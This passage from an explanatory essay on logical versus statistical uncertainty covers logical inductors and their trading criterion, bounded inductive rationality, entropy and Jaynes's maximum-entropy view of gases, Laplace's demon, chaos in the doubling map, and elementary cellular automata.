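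Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "the $n$th digit of π is a 7". Suppose that the market always prices $\varphi_n$ at 50 cents on day $n$, that a tenth of these sentences are true, and that the deductive process settles $\varphi_n$ on day $10n$. Suppose also, for now, that no trader can work out the digits sooner.

A trader that sells one share a day for 50 cents and pays out a dollar on one share in ten gains 40 cents a share on average, yet it does not exploit the market. On day 100 the deductive process has settled only the first ten sentences, on which the trader has made \$4. The other 90 are open, and in one plausible world all of them are true, which would cost the trader \$45. Its worst plausible worth is therefore −\$41, and it falls every day because open bets accumulate faster than settled ones.

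A more careful trader avoids this problem by limiting its open bets. It sells one share on day 1, waits until day 10 for the result, sells a share of $\varphi_{10}$, waits until day 100, and so on. The table compares the two traders, assuming that each has paid out on a tenth of its settled bets.

| Day | Worst plausible worth, selling every day | Settled bets, one open at a time | Worst plausible worth, one open at a time |
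|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −\$41 | 2 | \$0.30 |
| 1,000 | −\$410 | 3 | \$0.70 |
| 10,000 | −\$4,100 | 4 | \$1.10 |
| 1,000,000 | −\$410,000 | 6 | \$1.90 |

The careful trader may lose money at first, but if a tenth of the sentences it picks are true in the long run, its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit. A market would therefore fail the criterion if it kept the price at 50 cents, or at any price that stays above 10 cents by a fixed margin or keeps returning there. A trader that buys instead of selling likewise rules out prices that keep falling below 10 cents by a fixed margin. So the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ must approach 10 cents as $n$ grows.

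The gains come very slowly, with six bets settled in a million days, or more than 2,700 years. They can still count as exploitation, because the definition requires gains to grow without limit but sets no minimum rate.

This example wrongly assumes that an efficient trader can't know the $n$th digit of π by day $n$. A program can compute that digit in time polynomial in $n$, so the price would have to approach 0 or 1. For their exact example, Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function. The sentences about these digits stay short, but computing the digits soon becomes infeasible. In its usual form, the Ackermann function gives 3, 7 and 61 for the first three values of $n$, and the fourth value has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

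The careful trader also needs the sentences it picks, and not just the whole list, to be true a tenth of the time. The general theorem makes this a condition. Let $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)$ be 1 if the axioms prove $\varphi_i$ and 0 if they refute it. Let $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ be weights between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity, so that they pick out an endless selection from the list. A list is *pseudorandom* with frequency $p$ if

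$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = p$$

for every set of weights that an efficient program can produce, even with the help of the market's own prices. If an efficient program can write out the sentences, and the axioms settle each one, then for every logical inductor

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = p.$$

For the Ackermann digits of π this gives 10%, on the assumption that they pass the test.

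### How the algorithm sets its prices

The argument so far covers only how a logical inductor would have to behave if one existed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every deductive process by describing an algorithm that simulates the traders and sets prices they can't exploit.

The algorithm first lists every efficient trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit. If a program runs out of time, the algorithm replaces its orders with no trade. On day $n$ it considers the first $n$ traders on the list. It makes copies of each with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could make its losses exceed its budget in some plausible world.

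It then combines all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, the large trader can lose at most \$2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a big enough budget to do the same. That copy's gains would still be unlimited after being multiplied by its small weight, so the large trader would exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to stop the large trader from exploiting the market.

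Each day the market maker looks for prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain. In a simple case, there is one sentence with price $p$, and the large trader consists of two traders with equal weight. One uses 50 cents as its fair price and orders $0.5 - p$ shares. The other uses 10 cents and orders $0.1 - p$. Their combined order is $0.6 - 2p$, which is zero when $p$ is 0.3. At 30 cents the first trader buys a fifth of a share, the second sells a fifth of a share, and the market maker neither buys nor sells.

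For many sentences at once, the proof uses a map that adds the combined order to the price and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$p \mapsto \max\bigl(0, \min(1,\; p + T(p))\bigr),$$

where $T(p)$ is the order at price $p$. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the large trader orders nothing, except perhaps shares that it buys at \$1 or sells at nothing, on which it cannot make a profit.

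The theorem guarantees that such prices exist but does not give a way to find them. Applying the map repeatedly fails even for the two traders above, because a price that starts at 50 cents alternates between 50 and 10 cents. The algorithm instead tries every finite list of fractional prices in turn until it finds one at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below a dollar, so it never exploits the market, and neither does any other trader.

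If a tenth of the sentences in the example prove true, the buyer who pays 30 cents for shares worth 10 loses an average of 4 cents a day. After about 25 settled bets it has lost a dollar, and the algorithm stops placing orders for the copy with the \$1 budget. Copies with larger budgets last longer, but each extra dollar of budget halves a copy's weight. As the buyers drop out, the price at which the remaining orders cancel falls towards 10 cents.

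Brouwer's theorem applies only if traders adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate why with a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. At 49 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy it, but at 50 cents it is false and everyone should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would leave the algorithm no price to settle on, whereas one that changes its order gradually must pass through a price at which it does neither, where the algorithm can settle. With a new sentence of this kind each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 50 cents they will fall on.

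### What an inductor learns about prg

For prg, the simplest pattern is that every output is 0, 1 or 2. Let $\varphi_n$ now be "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each of these sentences is quick to write down and has a proof, although the proof may be enormously long. Under the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction*, this is enough. If an efficient program writes out a list of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, then

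$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1,$$

and for a list of sentences that the axioms refute, the limit is 0. The length of the proofs makes no difference. By day $n$ at the latest the price is close to \$1, once $n$ is large enough, while the run that would settle the matter takes $10^{n-1}$ days.

If the price kept dipping below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share at each dip, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the experience of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who kept receiving unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

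The three possible outputs are harder to predict one at a time, but their prices have to fit together:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\text{prg}(n)=0) + \mathbb{P}_n(\text{prg}(n)=1) + \mathbb{P}_n(\text{prg}(n)=2) \to 1.$$

If each cost 30 cents, a trader who knew nothing about what prg does could buy all three for 90 cents and be sure of getting a dollar back. The same argument works for any list of alternatives that an efficient program can write out, as long as the axioms prove that exactly one is true in each case. It also bears on Skipper and Bjerring's complaint that weakened theories let a reasoner be incompetent at everything. A logical inductor may for a while give probability 9/10 to each of two different last digits of the same number, but it cannot keep making that kind of mistake forever.

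Traders can also use partial clues. Suppose prg prints 2 more often on inputs where a second, much faster program prints 17. A trader can run the fast program first and bet on 2 only for those inputs, so the market could not keep a single price for all inputs.

Do the prices deserve to be taken at face value? Forecasters call a set of probabilities calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% turn out to be true. For a list of sentences that an efficient program can write out and the axioms settle, consider the days on which the price of $\varphi_i$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and suppose that there are infinitely many. Roughly,

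$$\frac{\text{number of true } \varphi_i \text{ with } a < \mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i) < b,\ i \le n}{\text{number of } \varphi_i \text{ with } a < \mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i) < b,\ i \le n}$$

ends up between $a$ and $b$ if it converges at all. (The exact theorem counts days near the edges of the range only in part, again to keep the trader's orders smooth.)

The proviso about convergence matters because the fraction of true sentences may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list in which the first sentence stands alone, the next ten are all true or all false together, then the next hundred, then the next thousand. An unpredictable digit of π decides each group. A sensible reasoner gives every sentence 50%, but its predictions look far too low after a billion true sentences in a row, and far too high after the next false group. The theorem guarantees only that the fraction keeps coming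 back close to the right range. The average gap between price and truth does shrink to zero if an efficient program can find out how each prediction turned out before the reasoner makes the next one.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" claims have come true too rarely can raise the average by assigning 80% to a few claims that are certain to be true. Another theorem addresses this by allowing a critic to choose which predictions to count. If the critic uses an efficient method to choose them, and the frequency of truth among them converges, the prices show no lasting bias on those predictions.

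Some programs never finish. A search for a contradiction in set theory is one of them, if the axioms are consistent. Suppose they are, and that the inductor's deductive process works from those same axioms. The price of "the search stops eventually" then does not go to zero, because the axioms cannot refute it. But for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "the search stops within $f(n)$ steps" does go to zero as $n$ increases.

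### Two descriptions of the same digits

The deductive process is the low-level computation here. To settle a sentence about a digit of π, it has to do the arithmetic that produces the digit, and to settle a sentence about prg, it has to follow the run to the end or find some other proof. The trader that sells sevens can work without doing any of this, because it only needs to recognise sentences of a certain form, store one number (10%), and track its open bets.

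This makes the trader a high-level model of the computation. It treats all the digits as one group and ignores their differences. It can estimate how many of the next thousand digits will be sevens, and can price a share in any one of them, but it cannot predict which ones will be sevens. The trader that uses the fast program to predict prg has a finer model, with two groups of inputs instead of one. When the deductive process reaches a particular sentence, the exact answer replaces the estimate and the price moves to 0 or 1.

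The algorithm starts with even less information than the trader. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it can receive its theorems simply as statements about numbered sentences, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". All its predictions about arithmetic come from patterns that traders find in such a list.

Whether 10% is the right price depends on how much computing the traders can do. In the example of the $n$th digit of π, a probability that one class of traders couldn't beat was a blunder for a more powerful class. A coin's probability of heads doesn't depend on the bettor's computing power. Otherwise, the trader reasons as a statistician would about a coin, counting past results and expecting future ones to be similar, except that the deductive process supplies the missing digits without any observation.

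This also partly answers what could justify a probability of 1/4 or 1/10 for a digit that is already fixed. A reasoner that keeps choosing other prices loses money without limit to an opponent restricted to polynomial-time computation. The theory's most serious limitation is that this is a good reason for a policy of saying 10%, but not for saying 10% about one particular digit.

### The price of guarantees in the limit

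Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. One could take a logical inductor, set all its prices to zero on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any single day, and it provides no guarantee for a robot that has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime.

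There is also no general method for working out how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above 99 cents if it is a theorem, and likewise a day for 99.9 cents and every threshold closer to \$1. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence has a proof, the search finds it. If it has none, the price settles some distance below \$1, so it will eventually be below one of the thresholds after the day named for it. But no program can decide whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so no program can name these days.

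The argument uses the fact that the price of a sentence without a proof stays below \$1 in the limit. If the price did approach \$1, a trader could buy a share of the sentence's negation for less than 50 cents, then another for less than 25, then another for less than 12.5, and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar in total. Because the axioms do not rule out the negation, there is always a plausible world in which every share pays.

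As a result, the price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" approaches \$1 as $n$ grows, but the price of the general claim that prg always prints one of the three does not, however many runs confirm it. Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should approach certainty in such a case. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

A logical inductor's prices become fully coherent in the limit. Each sentence's price converges, because a trader could exploit endless swings by buying low and selling high, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The prices cannot be both computable and fully coherent from the start. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies a classic definition by Gaifman and Marc Snir that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Defining such probabilities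 within arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth there, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The most natural weaker version, which relies on what the axioms prove, avoids that problem, but no program can compute its probabilities either. A logical inductor can be computed because its prices on any given day need not be fully coherent, and they become so only in a limit that it never reaches.

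The algorithm is too slow for any practical use. To test a single list of prices, it has to check every way of making the traded sentences true or false. For 100 sentences there are more than $10^{30}$ ways, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of lists each day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory, but many practical methods that combine the advice of several predictors share its basic idea. They suggested trying a small version of the algorithm, with a narrow subject, very fast traders and approximate prices, and left open whether it would work.

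The algorithm also cannot be directed to concentrate on sentences related to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so Savage's question about when a calculation is worth the effort remains unanswered. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do nor a usable estimate of how much computation a given task will need.

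### From beliefs to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. In its example, an agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.6 and the value of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory can only recommend computing the digit, as Savage complained, but taking the 0.6 seems right if nobody can predict the digit better than chance.

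Garrabrant showed in 2017 that an agent can't solve this by taking probabilities from a logical inductor and choosing the option with the highest expected value, because it is hard to say what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. For example, option A pays 1/2, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it was going to choose A would know that B was worth 1, and would choose B, which would then pay 0.

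Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question by judging an agent only on rewards that it actually receives. In each round $t$ the agent chooses an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives $r_t$. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run, so that $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \le T}(e_t - r_t)$ has no limit point above 0.
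- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The total of rewards minus promises over those tests must fall towards minus infinity at the rounds where the agent turns the hypothesis down.

Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can choose as its reward either a known amount $x_t$ or the $2^t$th binary digit of π. The hypothesis "take $x_t$ and expect $x_t$" is always accurate, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the hypothesis "bet on the digit and expect 0.49" earns more than 0.49 on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument applies to 0.499 and so on, so in the limit the estimate must be at least 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn the larger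 of $x_t$ and 1/2 on average. To do that, it must bet on the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and take the known amount when $x_t$ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much runs out of money. Small allowances let it try again later. These shrink fast enough that their average over time approaches zero, but the total each hypothesis receives grows without limit.

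The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and far less than a search through lists of prices would take. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to $g(t)$, the agent can run in time proportional to $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ may grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no such agent can run within the hypotheses' time limit.

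The guarantee still concerns only the long run. An agent may bet badly on the digits of π for any finite number of rounds, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could determine the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture today. The agent's estimates also lack much of the coherence that makes a logical inductor's prices resemble probabilities, because they cover only the choices in front of it and need not be consistent with one another. Oesterheld and colleagues list as an open question whether a modified criterion could restore that coherence.

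## A gas in a box, where the low-level facts were never observed

Anyone who bet on prg could read the whole program and lacked only the time to run it. The laws of motion and the position and velocity of every molecule fix what a sealed box of gas will do, but a physicist who has only a temperature and a pressure reading doesn't know those positions and velocities. Her uncertainty is statistical, because a vast number of microstates would produce the same two readings.

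She can still make good predictions without knowing where any molecule is. For example, if she halves the gas's volume and keeps its temperature the same, the pressure will roughly double.

### Twenty molecules

A summary of a gas can leave almost every detail undetermined and still support good predictions. Suppose a box contains 20 numbered molecules. The full microstate is 120 numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. To keep the counting simple, we can record only whether each molecule is in the left or right half of the box. This is coarse-graining, which means grouping many detailed states together and describing the system only by which group it is in.

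Each molecule has two possibilities, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, arrangements. Someone who considers them all equally likely lacks 20 bits of information, one for each molecule. Now suppose that an instrument finds ten molecules in each half. The number of arrangements that fit this reading is

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756, \qquad \log_2 184{,}756 \approx 17.5.$$

The macrostate "ten and ten" supplies only 2.5 of the 20 bits, leaving about 17.5 unknown. Molecule 7 is on the left in exactly half of the remaining arrangements, so the reading doesn't help locate it.

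Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy in physics rests on the same kind of count. As Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, set it out, the Boltzmann entropy of a gas is

$$S = k \log W,$$

where $k$ is a constant and $W$ measures how many microstates look the same as the actual one on the macroscopic scale. (Positions and velocities vary continuously, so for a real gas $W$ is a volume in the space of possible states.) In the small gas, "ten and ten" has the highest entropy of the 21 possible counts. "All on the left" has the lowest, along with "all on the right", because only one arrangement fits it.

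Even without the instrument, we can predict roughly how the molecules will divide. Bricmont (2019), in *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws*, explains this by the law of large numbers, using coin tosses in place of molecules. When the number of tosses is large, nearly all possible sequences have close to half heads. The table applies this to gases of three sizes, counting every arrangement as equally likely.

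| Molecules | Chance that 45% to 55% are on the left | Bits still unknown after learning that the split is exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 17.5 |
| 200 | 86% | 196 |
| 2,000 | over 99.999% | 1,994 |

As the gas gets larger, its averages become easier to predict, but the number of unknown bits grows. With $10^{22}$ molecules, about as many as in a mug of air, the share of them in the left half will practically never differ from a half by more than one part in ten billion. Yet learning that the split is exactly equal would supply only about 37 of the $10^{22}$ missing bits.

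The pressure of a gas is predictable because it comes from enormous numbers of molecules hitting the wall, and it makes almost no difference which ones hit. A forum post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, uses the gas as its first example of a high-level model because a few statistics, such as the number of particles and their average energy, are enough to predict the pressure very precisely.

This works only if the molecules move more or less independently. If they all stuck together in one lump, the share on the left would be either 0 or 100%, however many molecules there were. The prediction must also cover a wide enough range. An even split is the most common count for 20 molecules, but it covers only 17.6% of the arrangements. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) points out that Boltzmann's counting argument shows only that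 the equilibrium macrostate, in which a gas has settled down, contains more microstates than any other macrostate. It doesn't show that this macrostate contains most of the microstates, and in some systems it doesn't contain most of them.

### Jaynes and the best guess from incomplete information

The gas is in one particular microstate, and nobody chose it at random, so it isn't obvious what the probabilities describe. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that they describe the observer's information. In his 1957 paper *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, he proposed treating statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave, as a form of statistical inference rather than as a physical theory.

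His rule for choosing the probabilities uses entropy in the sense of information theory,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of arrangement $i$. Many sets of probabilities may agree with what the observer knows, and she should choose the set with the greatest entropy. If she knows only that there are 20 molecules, the rule gives all 1,048,576 arrangements the same probability.

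Suppose she also learns that, on average, 15 of the molecules are on the left. The rule then puts each molecule on the left with probability 3/4, independently of the others, which gives an entropy of about 16.2 bits. She could also match the average by giving a probability of 3/4 to "all on the left" and 1/4 to "all on the right". That would give an entropy of only 0.8 bits, because the molecules would always be on the same side as each other, and she has no evidence for that.

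According to Jaynes, these estimates are the best that the available information allows, whether or not experiment agrees with them. Bricmont, who defends a similar view, points out that a failed prediction shows that the information was incomplete. Someone who knows only that a coin looks symmetrical is right to give heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin then lands tails a thousand times, the reasoning was still sound, but the coin was probably not symmetrical. Similarly, if a gas behaves differently from the maximum-entropy prediction, something the physicist did not know about is constraining it.

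The number of missing bits also depends on what the observer measures. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. An experimenter who works with its temperature and pressure finds a different entropy from one who works with its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. He concludes, in a passage quoted in *What is Information?* (2016), that entropy is a property of "the particular experiments you or I choose to perform".

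Suppose that molecules 1 to 10 of the small gas are red and the others blue. An observer who can't see colour and counts ten molecules on each side lacks 17.5 bits of information about the arrangement. One who can see colour, and finds five of each colour on each side, lacks only about 16 bits, because 252 × 252 = 63,504 arrangements fit what she has seen.

Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, argue that thermodynamic quantities can be relative to someone's means of manipulating a system without being subjective. They compare this to the theory of relativity, in which the time between two events depends on the frame of reference, but everyone agrees what it is in any given frame. The bits here are likewise not a matter of opinion, since the colour-blind observer can check the figure of 63,504 as easily as anyone else.

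### Would heat flow if nobody were ignorant?

The best-known objection to Jaynes is that ignorance can't make anything happen. Robertson and Prunkl quote the philosopher David Albert, who asked why our ignorance would make milk dissolve in coffee. Goldstein and colleagues apply the same objection to heat, which flows from hotter bodies to cooler ones in distant stars and did so before there were any people. If entropy measures what an observer doesn't know, it is hard to see how it could explain that flow.

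Jaynes's answer, which he gives in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), is that probabilities do not push molecules around. A gas is always in some definite state, and the laws of mechanics determine what happens next. But the overwhelming majority of the microstates that fit a given macrostate lead to the same macroscopic behaviour. If someone removes a partition that confined a gas to the left half of a box, the gas spreads out because nearly every microstate it could have been in leads to spreading. The physicist uses probabilities because she doesn't know the microstate, and she can be confident because the majority is so large. (Bricmont cautions that a rather artificial model demonstrates this in detail, but that nobody has demonstrated it in general for realistic systems.)

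Goldstein and colleagues give an example that this answer doesn't fully address. An isolated room contains a battery-powered heater, and an observer doesn't know whether it is on. After ten minutes, the room's entropy is higher if the heater was on than if it was off. If the observer gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and calculates the entropy from those beliefs, the result is the average of the two possible entropies plus one bit for the unknown switch, which is wrong whether the heater was on or off.

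This seems a good reason not to equate thermodynamic entropy with what an observer doesn't know. Goldstein and colleagues prefer to count the microstates that look like the room's actual one, which gives the same answer whether or not anyone is watching. But their example doesn't count against using probabilities to make predictions, as Jaynes did. The observer is unsure about the heater, has reason to assign probabilities to it, and can't find out without looking at the switch or feeling the air.

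### With every position and velocity on paper

Now suppose the physicist learns the exact position and velocity of each of the 20 molecules and the exact laws that govern them. She then knows which half each molecule is in, so the 17.5 missing bits are gone. No bits are missing about the future either, because the laws are deterministic and these facts fix everything that will happen in the box. But she still doesn't know whether molecule 7 will be on the left in an hour.

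If the molecules were points that never hit one another, she could find out quickly. Suppose the box is 10 centimetres wide and molecule 7 starts 3 centimetres from the left wall, moving straight across at 300 metres per second. In an hour it will travel 108 million centimetres. A round trip is 20 centimetres, which divides into 108 million exactly, so the molecule will be back where it started, on the left. The physicist can skip more than ten million bounces, just as someone who has noticed that the last digits of powers of seven repeat in a cycle can skip a million multiplications.

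If the molecules are large enough to collide often, this shortcut fails. Each collision changes the paths of two molecules, which affects which collisions happen later. Nobody knows a general formula for the outcome, so the physicist has to work through the collisions in order. Until she does, she is logically uncertain about where molecule 7 will be. The cellular automata in the next section pose the same difficulty in a much simpler setting.

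She might well still give "left" a probability of 1/2, as she would have before she received the list, but for a different reason. Earlier, many microstates fitted her readings, and about half of them would put the molecule on the left. Now only one microstate fits, and it leads to one answer. She can defend the 1/2 by running many shorter calculations of the same kind and finding that the molecule ends up on the left in about half of them. A trader in the previous section's market would arrive at a price in the same way.

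Even the behaviour of the gas as a whole may be uncertain in this way. Bricmont describes a gas that has spread from one half of a box to fill the whole box. If someone could exactly reverse every molecule's velocity, the gas would retrace its path and gather in the original half. Just after the reversal, its density would still be even throughout the box. A physicist who looked only at the density would expect it to stay even, and she would be right for almost every microstate with that density. A physicist who knew every molecule's position and velocity would have enough information to predict that this gas would return to one half, but she might not realise this without doing the calculation.

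*Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* quotes the view that if we knew the position and motion of every molecule, it would be "pointless to continue speaking of the temperature". That is true for someone who can also work out what the molecules will do. The physicist with the list of positions and velocities can't, so she still needs the temperature, which she can easily calculate from the velocities. She first used the high-level model because she had no list, and she now uses it because calculating the motion of every molecule would take too long.

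### Laplace's demon and the apprentices

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence so great that nothing would be uncertain to it, in the future or in the past. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, divide this demon's powers into three:

- He can observe the exact initial state of a system.
- He knows the true law by which the state changes over time.
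- He can calculate the result for any starting state and any length of time, arbitrarily fast.

Bricmont notes that every probability is 0 or 1 for such a being. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices who lack some of its powers. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law but can make only imprecise observations. The Freshman Apprentice also observes imprecisely, and his version of the law is slightly wrong. Both can still calculate without limit, so neither is ever logically uncertain. The physicist with the list, by contrast, has exact facts but a limited ability to calculate.

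| | Observes the exact state | Knows the true law | Calculates without limit | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's demon | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Senior Apprentice | no | yes | yes | statistical |
| Freshman Apprentice | no | no | yes | empirical, about both the state and the law |
| Physicist with the list | yes | yes | no | logical |

Statistical uncertainty thus comes from not having observed the low-level facts, while logical uncertainty comes from not having calculated what follows from them. Not knowing the physical laws is another kind of empirical uncertainty. Weather forecasters face all three kinds of uncertainty.

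Frigg and colleagues compared the apprentices in a simulation of fish in a pond. Let $r$ be the density of the fish, as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman believed that the density changes each week according to

$$r \mapsto 4r(1-r).$$

The true law differed so little from the one he used that his forecast for a single week was never wrong by more than about 0.005. To allow for imprecise observation, both apprentices started with the same 1,024 possible values of $r$ and calculated what would happen to each.

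The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all by the eighth. At that point, the Senior Apprentice's forecast still gave a fair picture of where the true density might be, while the Freshman's assigned the true density a low probability and gave high probabilities to others.

Both apprentices used the first section's formula for empirical uncertainty, which assumes the rule $f$ is known, but the Freshman had the wrong $f$. To do better, he would have had to spread his probability over different laws as well.

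### Chaos and the doubling map

The fish population is chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two starting values grow until the two futures have nothing to do with each other. People easily confuse chaos with a lack of computing power, because both can make a deterministic system look random. A very simple chaotic rule, which Bricmont also uses as an example, shows the difference:

$$x \mapsto 2x \bmod 1.$$

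The doubling map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 1.2 and then 0.2. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crossed the point. So 0.1101 becomes 0.101, then 0.01, then 0.1. The first digit after the point shows which half of the interval the number is in, with 0 for the left half and 1 for the right.

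Suppose someone has measured the starting number to 20 binary places, so that it could lie anywhere in an interval about a millionth wide. Every step doubles that width. After 20 steps the rule has deleted all 20 measured digits, and the number could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If each unmeasured digit was equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, the number now has a probability of 1/2 of being in either half of that range. Bricmont notes that the rule is then equivalent to a series of fair coin tosses.

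Thinking can't help here, because the answer depends on digits that nobody has measured. Even the Senior Apprentice, with unlimited computing power, could do no better than 1/2. A better instrument would help, but each extra binary digit it measures extends the forecast by only one step. Forecasting a thousand steps ahead would require measuring the starting number to about one part in $10^{301}$.

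If the starting number is exactly 1/7, the same rule gives

$$\tfrac{1}{7} \to \tfrac{2}{7} \to \tfrac{4}{7} \to \tfrac{1}{7},$$

because doubling 4/7 gives 8/7, which leaves 1/7 when the whole number is dropped. The values repeat every three steps. Dividing 1,000 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so after 1,000 steps the number is 2/7. The rule is as chaotic as before, and it would still double any error at every step, but here there is no error to double. As with the last digit of $7^{1{,}000{,}003}$, anyone who is unsure of the result only has to notice the cycle.

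Chaos does make careless calculation unreliable. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores 1/7 as a binary fraction with a limited number of digits, so the stored number differs slightly from 1/7, and the doubling rule magnifies the difference. A program that applies the rule to the stored number runs out of digits after 54 steps and gives 0 from then on. Keeping 1/7 as an exact fraction avoids the problem.

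Not every exact starting number allows such a shortcut. Suppose the number is π − 3, which begins 0.001001 in binary. After two steps it is in the right half, because the third digit is a 1. After $10^{100}-1$ steps, the half it is in depends on the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, the same digit that Oesterheld and colleagues' agent had to decide whether to bet on. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the starting number is already exact. The Senior Apprentice would know the answer at once, but anyone with an ordinary computer would still have to give each half a probability of 1/2.

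## A cellular automaton whose every cell is known

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a fixed rule that produces the next row from the current one. The complete low-level facts about it can fit on one line, whereas nobody could write down the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas. Because each cell is exactly black or white, there is no small measurement error for the rule to magnify, unlike in the doubling map. Someone who has the rule and the starting row is missing no facts, so if she doesn't know what colour a later cell will be, her uncertainty is purely logical.

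In an elementary cellular automaton, the simplest kind, the colour of a new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. These three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule has to give a result for each, so there are $2^8$, or 256, rules. Stephen Wolfram, who began to study them systematically in the early 1980s, numbers them by reading the eight results as a binary number.

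Let $l$, $c$ and $r$ be the left, centre and right cells above the new one, with 1 for black and 0 for white, and let $\oplus$ mean "exactly one of the two is 1". Two of the rules are

$$\text{Rule 90: } l \oplus r, \qquad \text{Rule 30: } l \oplus (c \text{ or } r).$$

Starting from one black cell, they produce these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | □□□□■□□□□ | □□□□■□□□□ |
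| 1 | □□□■□■□□□ | □□□■■■□□□ |
| 2 | □□■□□□■□□ | □□■■□□■□□ |
| 3 | □■□■□■□■□ | □■■□■■■■□ |
| 4 | ■□□□□□□□■ | ■■□□■□□□■ |

Under Rule 30, the three cells above the middle cell at step 3 are black, white and white, so $l$ is 1 and "$c$ or $r$" is 0, which makes the middle cell black. Under Rule 90, the cells to its upper left and upper right are both white, so it is white.

### A shortcut for Rule 90

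Both rules are equally easy to apply, but Rule 90 is much easier to predict far ahead. Under Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. A cell is therefore black if an odd number of routes lead down to it from the original black cell, with each step going diagonally left or right.

Binomial coefficients count these routes. At step 4 they are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Only the first and last are odd, so the last row of the table has black cells only at its ends.

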